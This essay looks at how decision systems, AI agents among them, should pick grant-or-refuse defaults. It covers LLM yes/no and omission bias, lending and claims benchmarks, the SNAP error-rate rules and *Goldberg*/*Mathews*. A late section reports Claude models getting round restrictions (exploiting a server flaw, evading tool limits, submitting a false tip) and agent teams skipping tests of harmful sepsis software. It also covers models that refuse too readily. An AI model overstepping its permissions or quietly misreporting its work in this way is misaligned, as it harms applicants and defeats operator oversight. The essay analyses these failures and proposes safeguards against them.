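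Small changes in presentation can shift a model's moral judgements. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to shift them. Huang (2026) therefore varied the wording, order and labels separately for ten newer models in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*.

With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action when endorsing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". About 70 of those points came from the choice of word and the rest from the order of the options. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model showed no clear preference for rejection. Turning reasoning on reduced the gap by 70 points.

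Some newer models were biased towards approval instead. GPT-5.6-Luna had little bias towards either word, but without reasoning it had a 42-point bias towards the affirmative verdict, whichever word stood for it. Claude Sonnet 5 had a smaller bias in the same direction. An agency that switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to one of these models might therefore go from too many refusals to too many approvals without changing its rules.

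Omission bias has also persisted in some later models. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses 218 pairs of questions in which doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes. In one pair, for example, a friend will put down an injured deer only if asked in the first question, and will do so unless stopped in the second. A model that answers "no" to both leaves the deer alive in one case and dead in the other, so it prefers inaction itself rather than either outcome.

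Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose inaction in both versions of 18% of the pairs and action in both versions of 0.5%. For xAI's Grok 4.3 the figures were 12% and 15%, so it had no clear lean towards inaction. Lee and colleagues had selected pairs likely to reveal the bias. In a random sample from their full set, the rate for five leading models was less than half as high. Asking a separate group of eight models to think step by step cut the average share of pairs where they chose inaction both times from 30% to 14%, but raised the share where they chose action both times from 6% to 14%.

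### Language models as loan underwriters

*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four small, openly available models on real US mortgage applications. Each application had two versions, one placing the home in a minority neighbourhood and the other in a matched white neighbourhood. The table shows how often each model refused applications in the 1,045 pairs for the Black group in Georgia.

| Model | Refusals, minority neighbourhood | Refusals, white neighbourhood |
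|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.5% | 63.2% |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 71.2% | 63.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.9% | 73.5% |

All four differences were statistically significant. Changing the neighbourhood led Llama-3.1-8B to refuse about 108 more applications. If the neighbourhood shouldn't matter, a model that approves one version of an application and refuses the other must be wrong about one of them, though these figures can't show how many refusals were wrong. The models also disagreed widely with each other. On the white-neighbourhood versions, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate was 28 percentage points higher than Mistral-7B's, so a lender's choice of model could affect applicants far more than the neighbourhood did.

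An applicant's writing style can also affect the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), researchers tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on versions of the same loan application written in flawless and error-filled English. The model favoured the flawless versions by 3.5 percentage points, yet mentioned language in only about 1% of its explanations. Lenders who check these explanations, and applicants who read them in refusal letters, would probably miss the bias.

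Tests of more capable agents often combine both kinds of error in one score. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested mortgage agents on synthetic financial records. The best closed model had an F1 score of 80.8%, and a method for calibrating the agents' confidence raised the peak score to 83.6%. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds. A model that misses many valid cases can get the same score as one that wrongly accepts many invalid ones, so a lender can't use F1 alone to choose a default. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026) has a similar limitation because it marks each final outcome only as right or wrong.

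### Language models as claims reviewers

*CHI-Bench* (2026) includes tasks in which an AI agent reviews prior authorisation requests for an insurer. The agent must apply the insurer's medical policy and cite the relevant section. Cases involve 9.2 clinical criteria on average, and some involve as many as 50.

A long list of criteria can lead even an unbiased reviewer to wrongly deny requests. Suppose that a treatment must meet nine criteria and that an agent judges each one correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others. The agent will wrongly deny 17% of fully valid requests (1 − 0.98⁹). It will wrongly approve only 1.7% of requests that fail exactly one criterion, because it must misjudge that criterion and judge the other eight correctly. Exemptions have the opposite effect, because wrongly finding that one applies can be enough to approve an ineligible request. This may help explain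 why Claude Opus 4.6 approved so many ineligible pilots after the researchers told it to look harder for exemptions.

Language models can also give too much weight to a customer's unverified claims. *The Follow-Up Effect* (2026) tested models on insurance, retail, banking and university cases in which the verified records showed that one required item, such as a receipt, was missing. The customer's note could claim to fill the gap, but the instructions told the model not to treat the note as fact. The paper found that models can favour such claims when they arrive separately from the original request. The test had 130 cases that the model should refuse and only 15 that it should approve, so it measures wrongful approvals much better than wrongful refusals.

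Real appeal decisions could provide a better test of denials, although they cover only those that patients appealed. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) includes a benchmark for predicting the outcomes of outside appeals and suggests that regulators could use accurate predictors for oversight.

### When errors become a default

If a system's errors all go one way, it has a default, even if nobody chose it. Suppose that 100,000 people apply for a benefit and 2,000 of them qualify only through an exemption. A model that refuses half of those 2,000 and decides every other case correctly is 99% accurate, but it denies the benefit to 1,000 people whom legislators wrote the exemption to help. Laws that let AI approve but not deny applications would send these refusals to a person, who would still have to notice the exemption that the model missed.

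Wrongful refusals are harder to escape when decision-makers use the same model. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of a group and their mistakes are independent, all three refuse only 0.8% of the group. If the lenders use the same model with similar prompts, the figure could be close to 20%. Someone claiming a public benefit usually has only one agency to apply to, and an appeal won't help much if the reviewer relies on the same model.

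Most people don't need a complicated exemption. In the British citizenship tests, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were right on all 99 cases, and GPT-5-mini made one mistake. The cheapest model, GPT-5-nano, wrongly refused 22 of the 43 applicants in the English-language test, so an agency that chose it to save money could turn away many ordinary applicants. Even a model that gets all 43 cases right could, statistically, have a true error rate of up to about 8%.

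Human reviewers make mistakes too, and 13% of the Medicare Advantage denials in the 2022 audit were wrong. That rate can't be compared directly with the models' scores, because it covers only real denials, while the models decided invented cases from complete, neatly listed facts. Simpson and colleagues didn't test caseworkers on the same cases, so their results don't show whether people would have spotted the veteran's exemption more often.

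Caseworkers differ, so an applicant may get a better decision from the next one. But their mistakes are scattered and hard to find, whereas an agency can test a model on hundreds of exemption cases before using it and again after each update. If the agency finds an error, it can correct the prompt for every office at once. It then needs to retest both valid and invalid cases, because a change that fixes three wrongful denials could also approve 20 ineligible applicants.

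## Which default suits which harm

No single default would have suited all the cases so far, because the two mistakes did different kinds of harm to different people. An error counts in the table if someone routinely measured it or held the decider responsible for it.

| Case | Default | Who bears a wrongful grant, and can anyone undo it? | Who bears a wrongful denial, and can anyone undo it? | Error that gets counted |
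|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer loans | Refuse | Lender and defaulting borrower; rarely | Applicant; sometimes, through another lender | Wrongful grants |
| Card payments during an outage | Grant, up to a limit | Card issuer; often, unless a thief used the card | Cardholder and shop; usually, though the shop may lose the sale | Both, in part |
| Pandemic business loans | Grant | Taxpayers and victims of identity theft; rarely | The firm; not if it has closed | Wrongful grants |
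| Prior authorisation | Refuse | Insurer; rarely, once it has paid | Patient; on appeal, but often too late | Denials that patients appeal |
| Medicare's WISeR pilot | Refuse, with a plan to grant in Ohio at first | Medicare; rarely, once it has paid | Patient and clinic; the doctor can resubmit, but the patient has still waited | Savings from refusals |
| UK child benefit, 2025 | Refuse | Taxpayers; partly | Family; arrears arrive later | Wrongful grants |
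| New Zealand benefit reviews | Refuse | Taxpayers; often, from later benefits | Claimant; arrears arrive later | Wrongful denials, but only afterwards |
| Pandemic unemployment payments | Grant, then refuse | Taxpayers and victims of identity theft; rarely | Claimant; back pay arrives later | Mostly wrongful grants |

In most of these cases, officials or firms counted wrongful approvals, while wrongful denials emerged through appeals, phone calls or later investigations. An official or firm that relies on its own records will therefore tend to underestimate the harm from refusals. Six features of the harm are a better guide to choosing a default.

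### Six features that favour one default or the other

A loss usually hurts more when one household bears all of it than when millions of people share it. Paying the UK's ineligible child benefit claimants for another five weeks would have cost about £2 million, or roughly 3p for each person in the country. Over the same period, a family with two children whose payments were wrongly suspended went without £225. This favours continuing to pay. In the pandemic business loans, however, a wrongful grant could leave one identity theft victim with a large debt, which favours refusing until somebody has checked the applicant's identity. A widely shared loss can still be large. The $64 billion of suspected fraud in those loans came to about $190 for every American.

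The better default is the one whose mistakes can still be corrected, so refusing first is easier to defend for a small cash benefit than for urgent treatment. New Zealand's welfare ministry repaired much of the harm by paying arrears to the people whose forms it hadn't read, but no payment can replace the therapy that a patient with a broken hip missed during her appeal. Sometimes neither mistake can be reversed. An insurer can't undo a nursing stay it wrongly approved or give back weeks of care it wrongly refused, so the choice depends on which loss is larger.

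The lower the cap on losses, the stronger the case for granting requests rather than checking them first. On the first day of an outage, a US bank can limit its unchecked losses on a standard debit card to $50, whereas the government could lose up to $10 million on one pandemic business loan. Designers can often add a cap where none exists, for example by limiting how long payments continue during a check. The cap has to apply to each person rather than each claim, since one fraudster filed about 250 unemployment claims under other people's numbers.

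**Visible or hidden mistakes.** Phone calls from families soon exposed the UK's wrongful suspensions, but a lender can refuse good borrowers for years without finding out. Hidden wrongful denials are a reason to grant at least some doubtful requests, and hidden wrongful grants are a reason to refuse them. Visibility is a weaker reason than the others for choosing a default, because noticing a mistake doesn't undo it.

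Approving requests by default attracts more invalid ones the longer the default is public and the more often one person can use it. Thieves can rarely plan for a card outage, but they had months to exploit pandemic unemployment assistance. Long exposure and repeated use therefore favour refusing by default, or at least checking identity. Those who decide on requests can also exploit a default. For example, an insurer can save money by not answering if its silence counts as refusal, which favours treating silence as approval.

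The more a delay costs the claimant, the stronger the case for paying while the claim is checked. Thirty days without child benefit would cost a UK family with two children about £190. The same wait would cost an average Californian on unemployment benefit about $1,400, when that person has probably lost their wages. But the state also loses $1,400 if it pays a fraudulent claim for those 30 days, so both sides are better off with a faster check than with a longer period under either default.

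### When the features conflict

Most of these features change one term in the earlier calculation of the grant threshold. A cap or a good chance of recovery lowers C_G, the cost of a wrongful grant. Costly delay raises C_D, the cost of a wrongful denial. Exploitation lowers p, the probability that a request is valid. Concentration can raise either cost, depending on who bears the loss. Visibility affects how many times a system repeats a mistake before someone corrects it.

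In consumer lending, a lender cannot see which of the applicants it refused would have repaid, which favours approving loans by default. However, it cannot recover the money it loses on bad loans, which favours refusing them. A reasonable compromise is therefore to make small loans to a random sample of refused applicants.

The conflict is harder to resolve in benefits for people on low incomes. Those with no savings suffer most when their payments stop, but an agency is also least likely to recover an overpayment from them. Suppose that wrongly stopping such a person's benefit does 500 of harm and that a wrongful payment costs the agency 300. The threshold is 300/800, or 37.5%. For a better-off claimant, both figures might be a tenth as large, because the claimant has savings and can repay most of the money. The threshold is then 30/80, which is also 37.5%.

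Both claimants should get the same default, but the poorer claimant's case warrants more care. If an accurate, immediate review costs 40, it is the cheapest option for the poorer claimant whenever the probability of eligibility is between 8% and about 87%, but it is never worth the money for the better-off claimant. When both mistakes are serious and hard to undo, improving the review can matter more than choosing the right default.

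### Should losses to the poorest count for more?

So far the costs have mostly been sums of money. The argument for giving extra weight to losses among people who can't absorb them has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A default should minimise harm to people, and money is only a rough measure of that harm.
2. Losing a given sum does more harm to someone without savings or other income, who may have to go without food or miss the rent.
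3. In programmes for people on low incomes, wrongful denials fall on those people, while wrongful grants fall mainly on taxpayers, who are better off on average.
4. In such programmes, therefore, a pound lost through a wrongful denial should count for more than a pound lost through a wrongful grant.

£100 matters more to someone with £100 than to someone with £10,000, but whether wrongful denials fall on poorer people depends on the programme. The assumption that they do fits welfare payments better than UK child benefit, which goes to many comfortable families, and it barely applies to a business loan for a prosperous firm.

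If w is the weight given to wrongful denials, the grant threshold becomes

C_G / (C_G + w × C_D).

When the two mistakes cost the same amount of money, the threshold is 50% without extra weight, 33% with a weight of 2, and 25% with a weight of 3. Economists often assume that the harm from losing a pound is inversely proportional to income. On that assumption, a weight of 3 would suit a programme whose claimants have a third of the average taxpayer's income.

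Even a small weight can reverse a close decision. California froze unemployment claims, about 55% of which were legitimate. If a wrongful payment cost 1.5 times as much money as a wrongful stoppage, the state should have kept paying only if more than 60% of the claims were legitimate, so the freeze was right without the weight. A weight of 1.25 on wrongful stoppages lowers that threshold to just under 55%, and the state should have kept paying. The weight applies only to costs measured in money. If C_D already includes the harm from missed rent and meals, adding a weight would count that harm twice.

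### Taxpayers, public support and useful hurdles

One objection is that some taxpayers and premium payers are poor too. A low-paid worker helps pay for fraudulent benefits, and a family that can barely afford its health insurance helps pay for other people's unnecessary treatment. The usual reply is that each of them loses very little from any one mistake. That reply is weaker if a programme has a fixed budget, because a wrongful grant may leave less for another poor applicant. Both losses would then fall on similar people, so the weight should be close to 1.

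Fraud may also erode support for a programme. Congress tightened the rules for pandemic unemployment assistance in December 2020, and a programme that loses its funding can't pay any eligible applicant. If each wrongful grant adds to that risk, it does more harm than the loss of the money paid out. The extra harm is hard to estimate, partly because public anger may not match the actual amount of fraud. The US Department of Agriculture stated that its error rate for food aid (SNAP) doesn't measure fraud (USDA, 2025). The House Freedom Caucus, a conservative group in Congress, nevertheless complained of "fraudulent SNAP payments" in a post about states' errors, according to Times Republican's *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance* (2026). Wrongful denials can also damage an agency's reputation, as Michigan found when its software falsely accused thousands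 of people of fraud.

A different objection is that making people work for a benefit can help a programme reach those who need it most, as Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) argued in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*. Suppose an application takes a day, which everyone values at 50. Somebody who would gain 300 from the benefit will apply, but somebody who would gain only 40 won't, so the agency screens out the weaker claim without measuring anyone's need.

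The argument holds only if the hurdle's burden on the needier person is no greater than what they would gain. If illness, irregular shifts or a lack of internet access raises that burden to 350, they drop out too. A better-off applicant who can finish the form in ten minutes may still apply, even though they would gain only 40.

The evidence suggests this happens fairly often. *Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026) cites a 2019 finding by Finkelstein and Notowidigdo that obstacles to enrolling in US food aid tend to be greater for needier people. However, people who enrolled in their experiment because they received information or help were, on average, better off than those who enrolled unaided, so removing one hurdle doesn't guarantee that the neediest will benefit. Prior authorisation for ADHD drugs in Pennsylvania screened patients slightly, but most of the fall in use was among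 people with the required diagnosis.

Application requirements are easier to justify when they test something relevant, such as identity, and when almost every eligible person can meet them. A long form tests patience and literacy as much as eligibility. If the system also refuses by default, it treats anyone who fails to complete the form as having no claim.

### What US courts have required before a payment stops

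In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide which of these considerations should prevail in a case about New York City residents who had lost, or were about to lose, their welfare payments. The city gave recipients seven days to request a review by a senior official and submit a written statement. If the official upheld the decision, the city stopped payments immediately, and the recipient could get a full hearing only afterwards.

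The Court held that the Constitution required a hearing before the payments stopped. The hearing could be informal, but recipients had to be able to speak to the person deciding the case, question opposing witnesses and bring a lawyer. The person deciding had to be impartial and give reasons for the decision.

The main reason was that stopping the money during a dispute might deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Someone searching for food and shelter would also find it harder to challenge the welfare office. The Court acknowledged that the state probably couldn't recover money it had paid to ineligible people before their hearings. It thought the state could limit this loss by holding hearings promptly, and that the remaining cost was worth bearing.

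Justice Black argued in dissent that the ruling forced the government to keep paying "money that it does not owe, never has owed, and never could owe", even to people who had lied to get it. He also thought elected legislators, not judges, should decide how to balance the interests.

The ruling did not make continued payment the default for everything. The Court noted that officials could act first and hold a hearing later when waiting would endanger the public, as when they seize food unfit to eat. Seizing food by mistake costs the owner money, but bad food could poison customers if officials wait to seize it.

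Disability benefits received less protection six years later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received benefits since 1968. A state agency reviewed his medical reports, told him it thought his disability had ended, and let him reply in writing before his payments stopped. The Court ruled six to two that this was enough, because he could have a full hearing afterwards and would get back pay if he won.

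The Court set out three factors for deciding how much protection a person is due before the government takes something away. The table applies them to both cases.

| Factor | Welfare (*Goldberg*) | Disability benefits (*Mathews*) |
|---|---|---|
| The person's interest in keeping the payment | Recipients needed it for food and housing | Eligibility didn't depend on poverty, and recipients might have other income |
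| The risk of a mistake, and how far extra procedures would reduce it | Decisions often depended on disputed facts and whether a witness was credible | Decisions depended mostly on doctors' written reports |
| The government's interest, including cost | Extra hearings and unrecoverable payments, which the recipients' need outweighed | A hearing for everyone who asked would cost more than it was worth |

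The person's interest corresponds roughly to the cost of a wrongful denial. The government's interest covers the cost of wrongful grants and of the review itself. The remaining factor adds a question about what the review would achieve. A hearing is worth holding if

(fall in the chance of a wrongful stoppage) × (harm from a wrongful stoppage) > cost of the hearing,

where the cost includes benefits paid to ineligible people in the meantime. If a hearing costs 200 and prevents ten wrongful stoppages in every 100 cases, each wrongful stoppage must do more than 2,000 of harm to justify it. The Court gave no such numbers, and judges could reach different results from the same three factors.

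The Court's treatment of delay in *Mathews* is open to criticism. A disabled worker waited more than a year between losing the benefit and getting a decision after a hearing, and was unlikely to find work in the meantime. According to government figures for 1965, the median disabled worker's household had an income of $2,836 and $940 in cash and other liquid assets. The Court accepted that the hardship could be significant, but reasoned that disabled workers as a group were likely to need the money less than welfare recipients. A rule based on a group's average need can leave its poorest members without protection. Food stamps and other welfare programmes reduced that problem but did not remove it.

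### How an error rate can set a default

A legislature can also influence a default without mentioning it, by choosing which mistakes to measure. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helped 42.4 million Americans buy food in the 2025 fiscal year. States decide who qualifies, but the federal government has paid for all the benefits, so states have lost little by paying too much. A law passed in July 2025 requires many states to pay a share of the benefits, based on their payment error rate, from October 2027.

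| State's payment error rate | Share of benefits the state must pay |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

A state's error rate is the sum of its overpayments and underpayments, divided by all the benefits it pays. For eligible households, errors of $58 a month or less don't count. The national rate was 10.62% in 2025 (USDA, 2026). *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, from CBPP, a think tank that opposes the law, reports that overpayments made up 9.28 percentage points of that and underpayments 1.33. A 15% share would cost California about $1.9 billion a year.

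Wrongly refusing an eligible household does not add to a state's payment error rate. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) observes that a state could eliminate its payment errors by refusing everyone. But Corinth shows that enrolling a household lowers the rate if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate. States therefore have an incentive to favor households whose eligibility is easy to prove.

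The danger is greater for eligible people with irregular earnings or missing documents. Suppose that the only doubt is whether a household qualifies at all. If it doesn't, its entire benefit counts as an error. A state with error rate R then improves its score by granting only if

1 − p < R, which rearranges to p > 1 − R.

At an error rate of 10%, the grant threshold is 90%, as though a wrongful grant did nine times as much harm as a wrongful denial. If the state reduces its error rate to 6%, the threshold rises to 94%, which implies a ratio of nearly 16 to 1. Members of Congress did not have to argue for either ratio. The calculation assumes that the state cares only about its score, but the law still requires it to enroll eligible applicants.

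Once a state has accepted a household, the same measure favors overpaying over underpaying. If a household should get $300, paying $400 produces an error of 100/400, or 25%, while paying $200 produces an error of 100/200, or 50%. An overpayment of up to $58 even improves the state's score slightly, because it increases the total paid without counting as an error.

The rules also give a few states a reason to tolerate mistakes, because a state whose error rate is above about 13.3% can postpone its first payment. Debt Dispatch's *States Are Gaming SNAP Error Rates to Avoid Federal Penalties* describes a report that New Mexico halted an effort to cut errors because falling below the cutoff could cost it up to $153 million. Measured error rates also vary by chance. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, found that the typical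 margin of error spans about 4.4 percentage points, more than twice the width of the middle bands. A state may therefore refuse more doubtful applicants and still see its measured rate go up.

It isn't yet clear how much the measure has changed decisions. The number of households receiving SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026. FRAC reports that states are asking for more proof and renewing benefits for shorter periods. CBPP's *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* (2026) argues that many people outside the groups targeted by the law's new eligibility limits are losing food aid.

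But when Corinth compared states, the pattern was weak. The number of households fell by an average of 10.3% in states with the strongest incentive to reduce errors and by about 7% in the others. Without Arizona, where the number halved, the 10.3% average becomes 9.0%, and Corinth found no statistically significant link between the incentive and the decline. This comparison can't detect an effect that was similar in every state. The same law also tightened work requirements.

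Supporters of the cost share have a reasonable case for making states pay for their own mistakes. *SNAP's New Cost Share Requirement Is a Blunt but Necessary Tool*, from the conservative think tank AEI, points out that states can reduce their share each year by becoming more accurate. Opponents may at least get more time, because a draft farm bill released on 6 December 2026 would delay the charge until the 2030 fiscal year, according to *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (Higham, 2026). Congress hasn't passed the bill.

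A delay would still leave wrongly denied benefits out of the error rate. Congress could add them, since states already review a sample of the households they refuse or cut off. Those reviews found errors in 43.81% of cases in 2024. FRAC treats that figure as the share of eligible people whom states wrongly refused or cut off, but USDA also counts late or unclear notices as errors, even when the decision was right. Reviewers would need to separate wrong decisions from notice errors and estimate how much each wrongly refused household should have received. They would also have to stop counting a refusal as correct when the applicant couldn't get through to a caseworker for the required interview.

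## How an AI agent should choose a default

An AI agent that processes applications may face a situation its instructions don't cover, such as a records service that fails overnight. It then has to grant, refuse or hold the waiting requests until somebody tells it what to do. The cases so far suggest a procedure with eight steps:

1. Find out what happens to the applicant if the agent does nothing. Someone applying for a first payment will get no money, while someone already on a benefit may keep it or may lose it automatically on a set date.
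2. Check whether the law or the operator, the organisation that runs the agent, has already set a default. In North Dakota, for example, an insurer's silence counts as approval.
3. Establish whether a tool has broken or the evidence about this applicant is weak.
4. List who would bear a wrongful grant and who would bear a wrongful denial, including people whose losses never appear in the operator's accounts.
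5. If the operator can cap or recover a loss, grant the request provisionally, or keep paying, while checking it.
6. Send a case to a person if a mistake would be very expensive or impossible to undo. Give a deadline and state what will happen if nobody replies.
7. Record which default applied and why.
8. Have people check a random sample of refusals as well as grants.

### Finding out what has failed

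Suppose an agent can't retrieve an applicant's payslip. It can test the service by requesting a document it has read before. If that fails too, the service is probably broken, and the missing payslip is no evidence against the applicant. If the known document arrives, the problem is probably with this file, and the agent should ask the applicant for another copy. It should also record a missing answer as missing, to avoid repeating Cloudflare's mistake with the bot scores.

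Many faults are brief, so the agent should retry before using any default. If a service usually recovers within an hour and an hour's wait does almost no harm, holding requests is the least harmful option. The agent needs a time limit on holding requests because, for a new applicant, a held request has the same effect as a refusal.

### A document service with 1,000 requests waiting

Suppose an agent approves emergency payments for a city, and the service that stores applicants' documents is down for several days. Of the 1,000 requests waiting, 900 are probably valid, judging by past experience. Refusing a valid request does 300 of harm. Granting an invalid one costs the city 500, but the city can recover 300 of that if it checks the request afterwards. Each check costs 10, and the city would have to check every request it had granted provisionally.

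Refusing everyone costs 900 × 300, or 270,000. Granting everything outright costs 100 × 500, or 50,000. Granting provisionally costs 100 × 200 in money the city can't recover plus 1,000 × 10 in checks, or 30,000.

Now suppose that word gets round. The next time the service fails, the city receives the usual 900 valid requests and 1,000 invalid ones.

| Default | 100 invalid requests | 1,000 invalid requests | Who bears the cost |
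|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all | 270,000 | 270,000 | Valid applicants, 300 each |
| Grant all outright | 50,000 | 500,000 | The city |
| Grant provisionally, then check | 30,000 | 219,000 | The city |

Granting everything cost much less than refusing everything in the first outage, but nearly twice as much in the second. Refusing everything becomes cheaper than granting everything once there are more than 540 invalid requests. Provisional granting cost the least in both outages, and it stays cheaper than refusing until there are about 1,240 invalid requests. The agent can't tell which requests are invalid while the service is down, but it can count the total. If 900 valid requests normally arrive, it should stop granting provisionally when the queue passes about 2,140, the sum of 900 valid requests and 1,240 invalid ones.

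The same people also bear the losses in both outages. Refusing requests costs the city nothing, so a city that counted only its own money would refuse everyone both times. In the second outage, this would save the city 219,000 but do 270,000 of harm to people with valid requests.

The result for the second outage depends heavily on how much the city recovers. The figure of 300 may be realistic for an applicant who misunderstood the rules, but people who apply because they heard about the fault are more likely to use a false name and disappear. If the city recovered nothing from the 900 extra applicants, provisional granting would cost 489,000, and refusing would be far cheaper.

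If the city paid only 200 at first and the other 300 after a check, it would lose at most 200 on each invalid request. Even if it recovered none of that money, its total for the second outage would again be 219,000. Valid applicants would have to wait for the 300, but partial payment would still be better than refusing everyone if the wait did each of them less than about 57 of harm.

### Handing a case to a person

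Some decisions are too serious for an agent to make even provisionally, such as approving a large loan to a business that may not exist or ending a patient's stay in a nursing facility. The agent should send these to a person and explain what is at stake and what will happen if nobody replies. For the patient, the agent might write that cover will continue for three more days if there is no reply by noon on Thursday. For the loan, the default would usually be to pay nothing yet.

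The agent should also know how many cases its reviewers can handle. A reviewer who needs ten minutes for each case can decide about 45 in a working day. If the agent sends 60 a day, at least a quarter of them will eventually go to the fallback, whatever the deadline, as happened to New Zealand's unread review forms. An agent with a full queue should reserve the reviewers for the highest-stakes cases and use a capped default for the rest.

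An operator who wants a second AI agent to do the reviewing should run it on a different model, so that it is less likely to repeat the first agent's mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues found no clear further improvement from choosing that model from another vendor, so the operator should test how often the two models fail together instead of relying on a difference in vendor.

A good record lets the operator reverse mistakes in bulk. It should include the fault, the default, who set it, the assumed share of valid requests and when the default ends. Once the document service is working, staff can find all 1,000 affected requests with one search.

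The audit shows whether the assumptions were right. Suppose an agent refuses 10,000 requests in a month and staff re-examine a random 200. If 20 of those refusals were wrong, the error rate is about 10%, give or take four percentage points, so the agent wrongly refused about 600 to 1,400 requests. Staff should decide each case before they see the agent's answer, since it might influence them. They also need to check a sample of approvals, or the operator could reduce wrongful refusals by approving more invalid requests without the audit detecting it. For loans, the file doesn't show whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the audit would have to include lending to some of those applicants.

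### What developers tell their models to do

AI developers publish general rules for how their models should behave, and operators have to turn these into specific defaults. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), for example, says that a model can reduce the impact of its errors by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds. An agent that can't reach the document service would express uncertainty by telling applicants that the service is down. A letter stating that they failed to provide proof would be false and might lead them to give up.

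According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, agents with incomplete instructions should fill in details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Doing nothing when in doubt doesn't necessarily achieve this, because a refusal has side effects too, and so does a payment that stops because the agent didn't act. An agent that counts only the consequences of its own actions will miss much of the harm in benefits and health insurance.

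Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be especially careful before destructive actions, because waiting for a person to confirm is most likely to be worth the delay then. For less serious choices, it encourages Claude to keep working and to make what it chose clear and easy to reverse. This fits the procedure well if the agent treats ending someone's benefit as potentially destructive, even when the software would end it automatically.

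These rules describe what developers want, but Anthropic acknowledges in the online edition of *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always match them.

### Agents that work around a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) provides evidence of such a mismatch in four kinds of behaviour on real websites and servers. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, got past a token or fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool.

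According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of these were cases of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website's records listed the tip as spam, and the tip never reached the police.

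Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company didn't publish the number of incidents or the share of runs affected, so it isn't clear how common the behaviour is. None of the published examples involved approving applications.

An agent told to finish 1,000 requests might respond to a broken document service by guessing what a payslip contained, or by finding the applicant's data somewhere it has no permission to look. It would then report an ordinary decision, and nobody would know that a default should have applied. Telling the agent to stop when the service fails is therefore weak protection by itself. The operator can build the limit into the payment software, which would reject any full grant without a document number from the service and any provisional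 grant above the cap. The software would then keep spending within what the operator had allowed, even if the agent didn't follow its instructions. Wrongful refusals need a similar barrier, such as software that won't send a refusal while the service is down.

### Teams that check less than one agent

Operators may also split the work among several agents, which can make it less likely that any of them notices a harmful default. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents, a manager and eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and which to discharge, so a missed case would mean wrongly denying a patient treatment.

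The instructions set two conflicting targets. The software should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even software that treated 27 of them and nobody else would cost $1,445 per patient.

When the agents were copies of Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points below the single agent's, which meant about 17 more missed patients out of 28. The drop was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only about one point for Sonnet 4.6 and five for Opus 4.1. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop of the five models, at three points. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that works well in a team on one task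 will do so on another.

The teams were less likely to test the finished software, discover that it harmed patients, or try to fix the harm once they found it. In a statistical analysis, these three differences explained 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, although the link was weaker for news. Another Claude model identified the behaviours by reading the transcripts, and the study covered only Claude models. It also used the single agent's balance between cost and safety as the target, but a hospital might prefer a different balance.

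Asking agents to review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was a written safety document combined with one agent that was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any part of it.

An approval system might have one agent to read documents, another to apply the rules and a third to write the letters. Each could do its job properly while the system refused nearly everyone with a foreign birth certificate. By analogy with the sepsis teams, the operator should make one agent responsible for following requests from start to finish, counting both kinds of error and pausing refusals if something looks wrong. The operator should also write down the default that all the agents have to apply. A person still needs to supervise the responsible agent, since it may share the other agents' mistakes.

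### Should an agent choose a default at all?

Choosing a default means deciding who should bear the harm from mistakes. The public can vote out legislators and challenge officials in court, but it cannot do either to an AI agent. The agent's choice may also reflect a tendency towards refusal or inaction learned in training, and it could affect thousands of people before anyone noticed.

This is a good reason for operators to choose the defaults themselves, before launch, for every failure they can foresee, but a weaker reason to forbid the agent from choosing when they have missed one. If the document service fails overnight and the agent does nothing, valid applicants go unpaid, and nobody voted for that policy either. Operators can let the agent choose a temporary default, with a cap on each payment and on the total. The agent would tell a named official at once, and the default would end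 the next working day unless the official renewed it. If the agent can't cap the loss, it should hold the requests and ask for an urgent decision.

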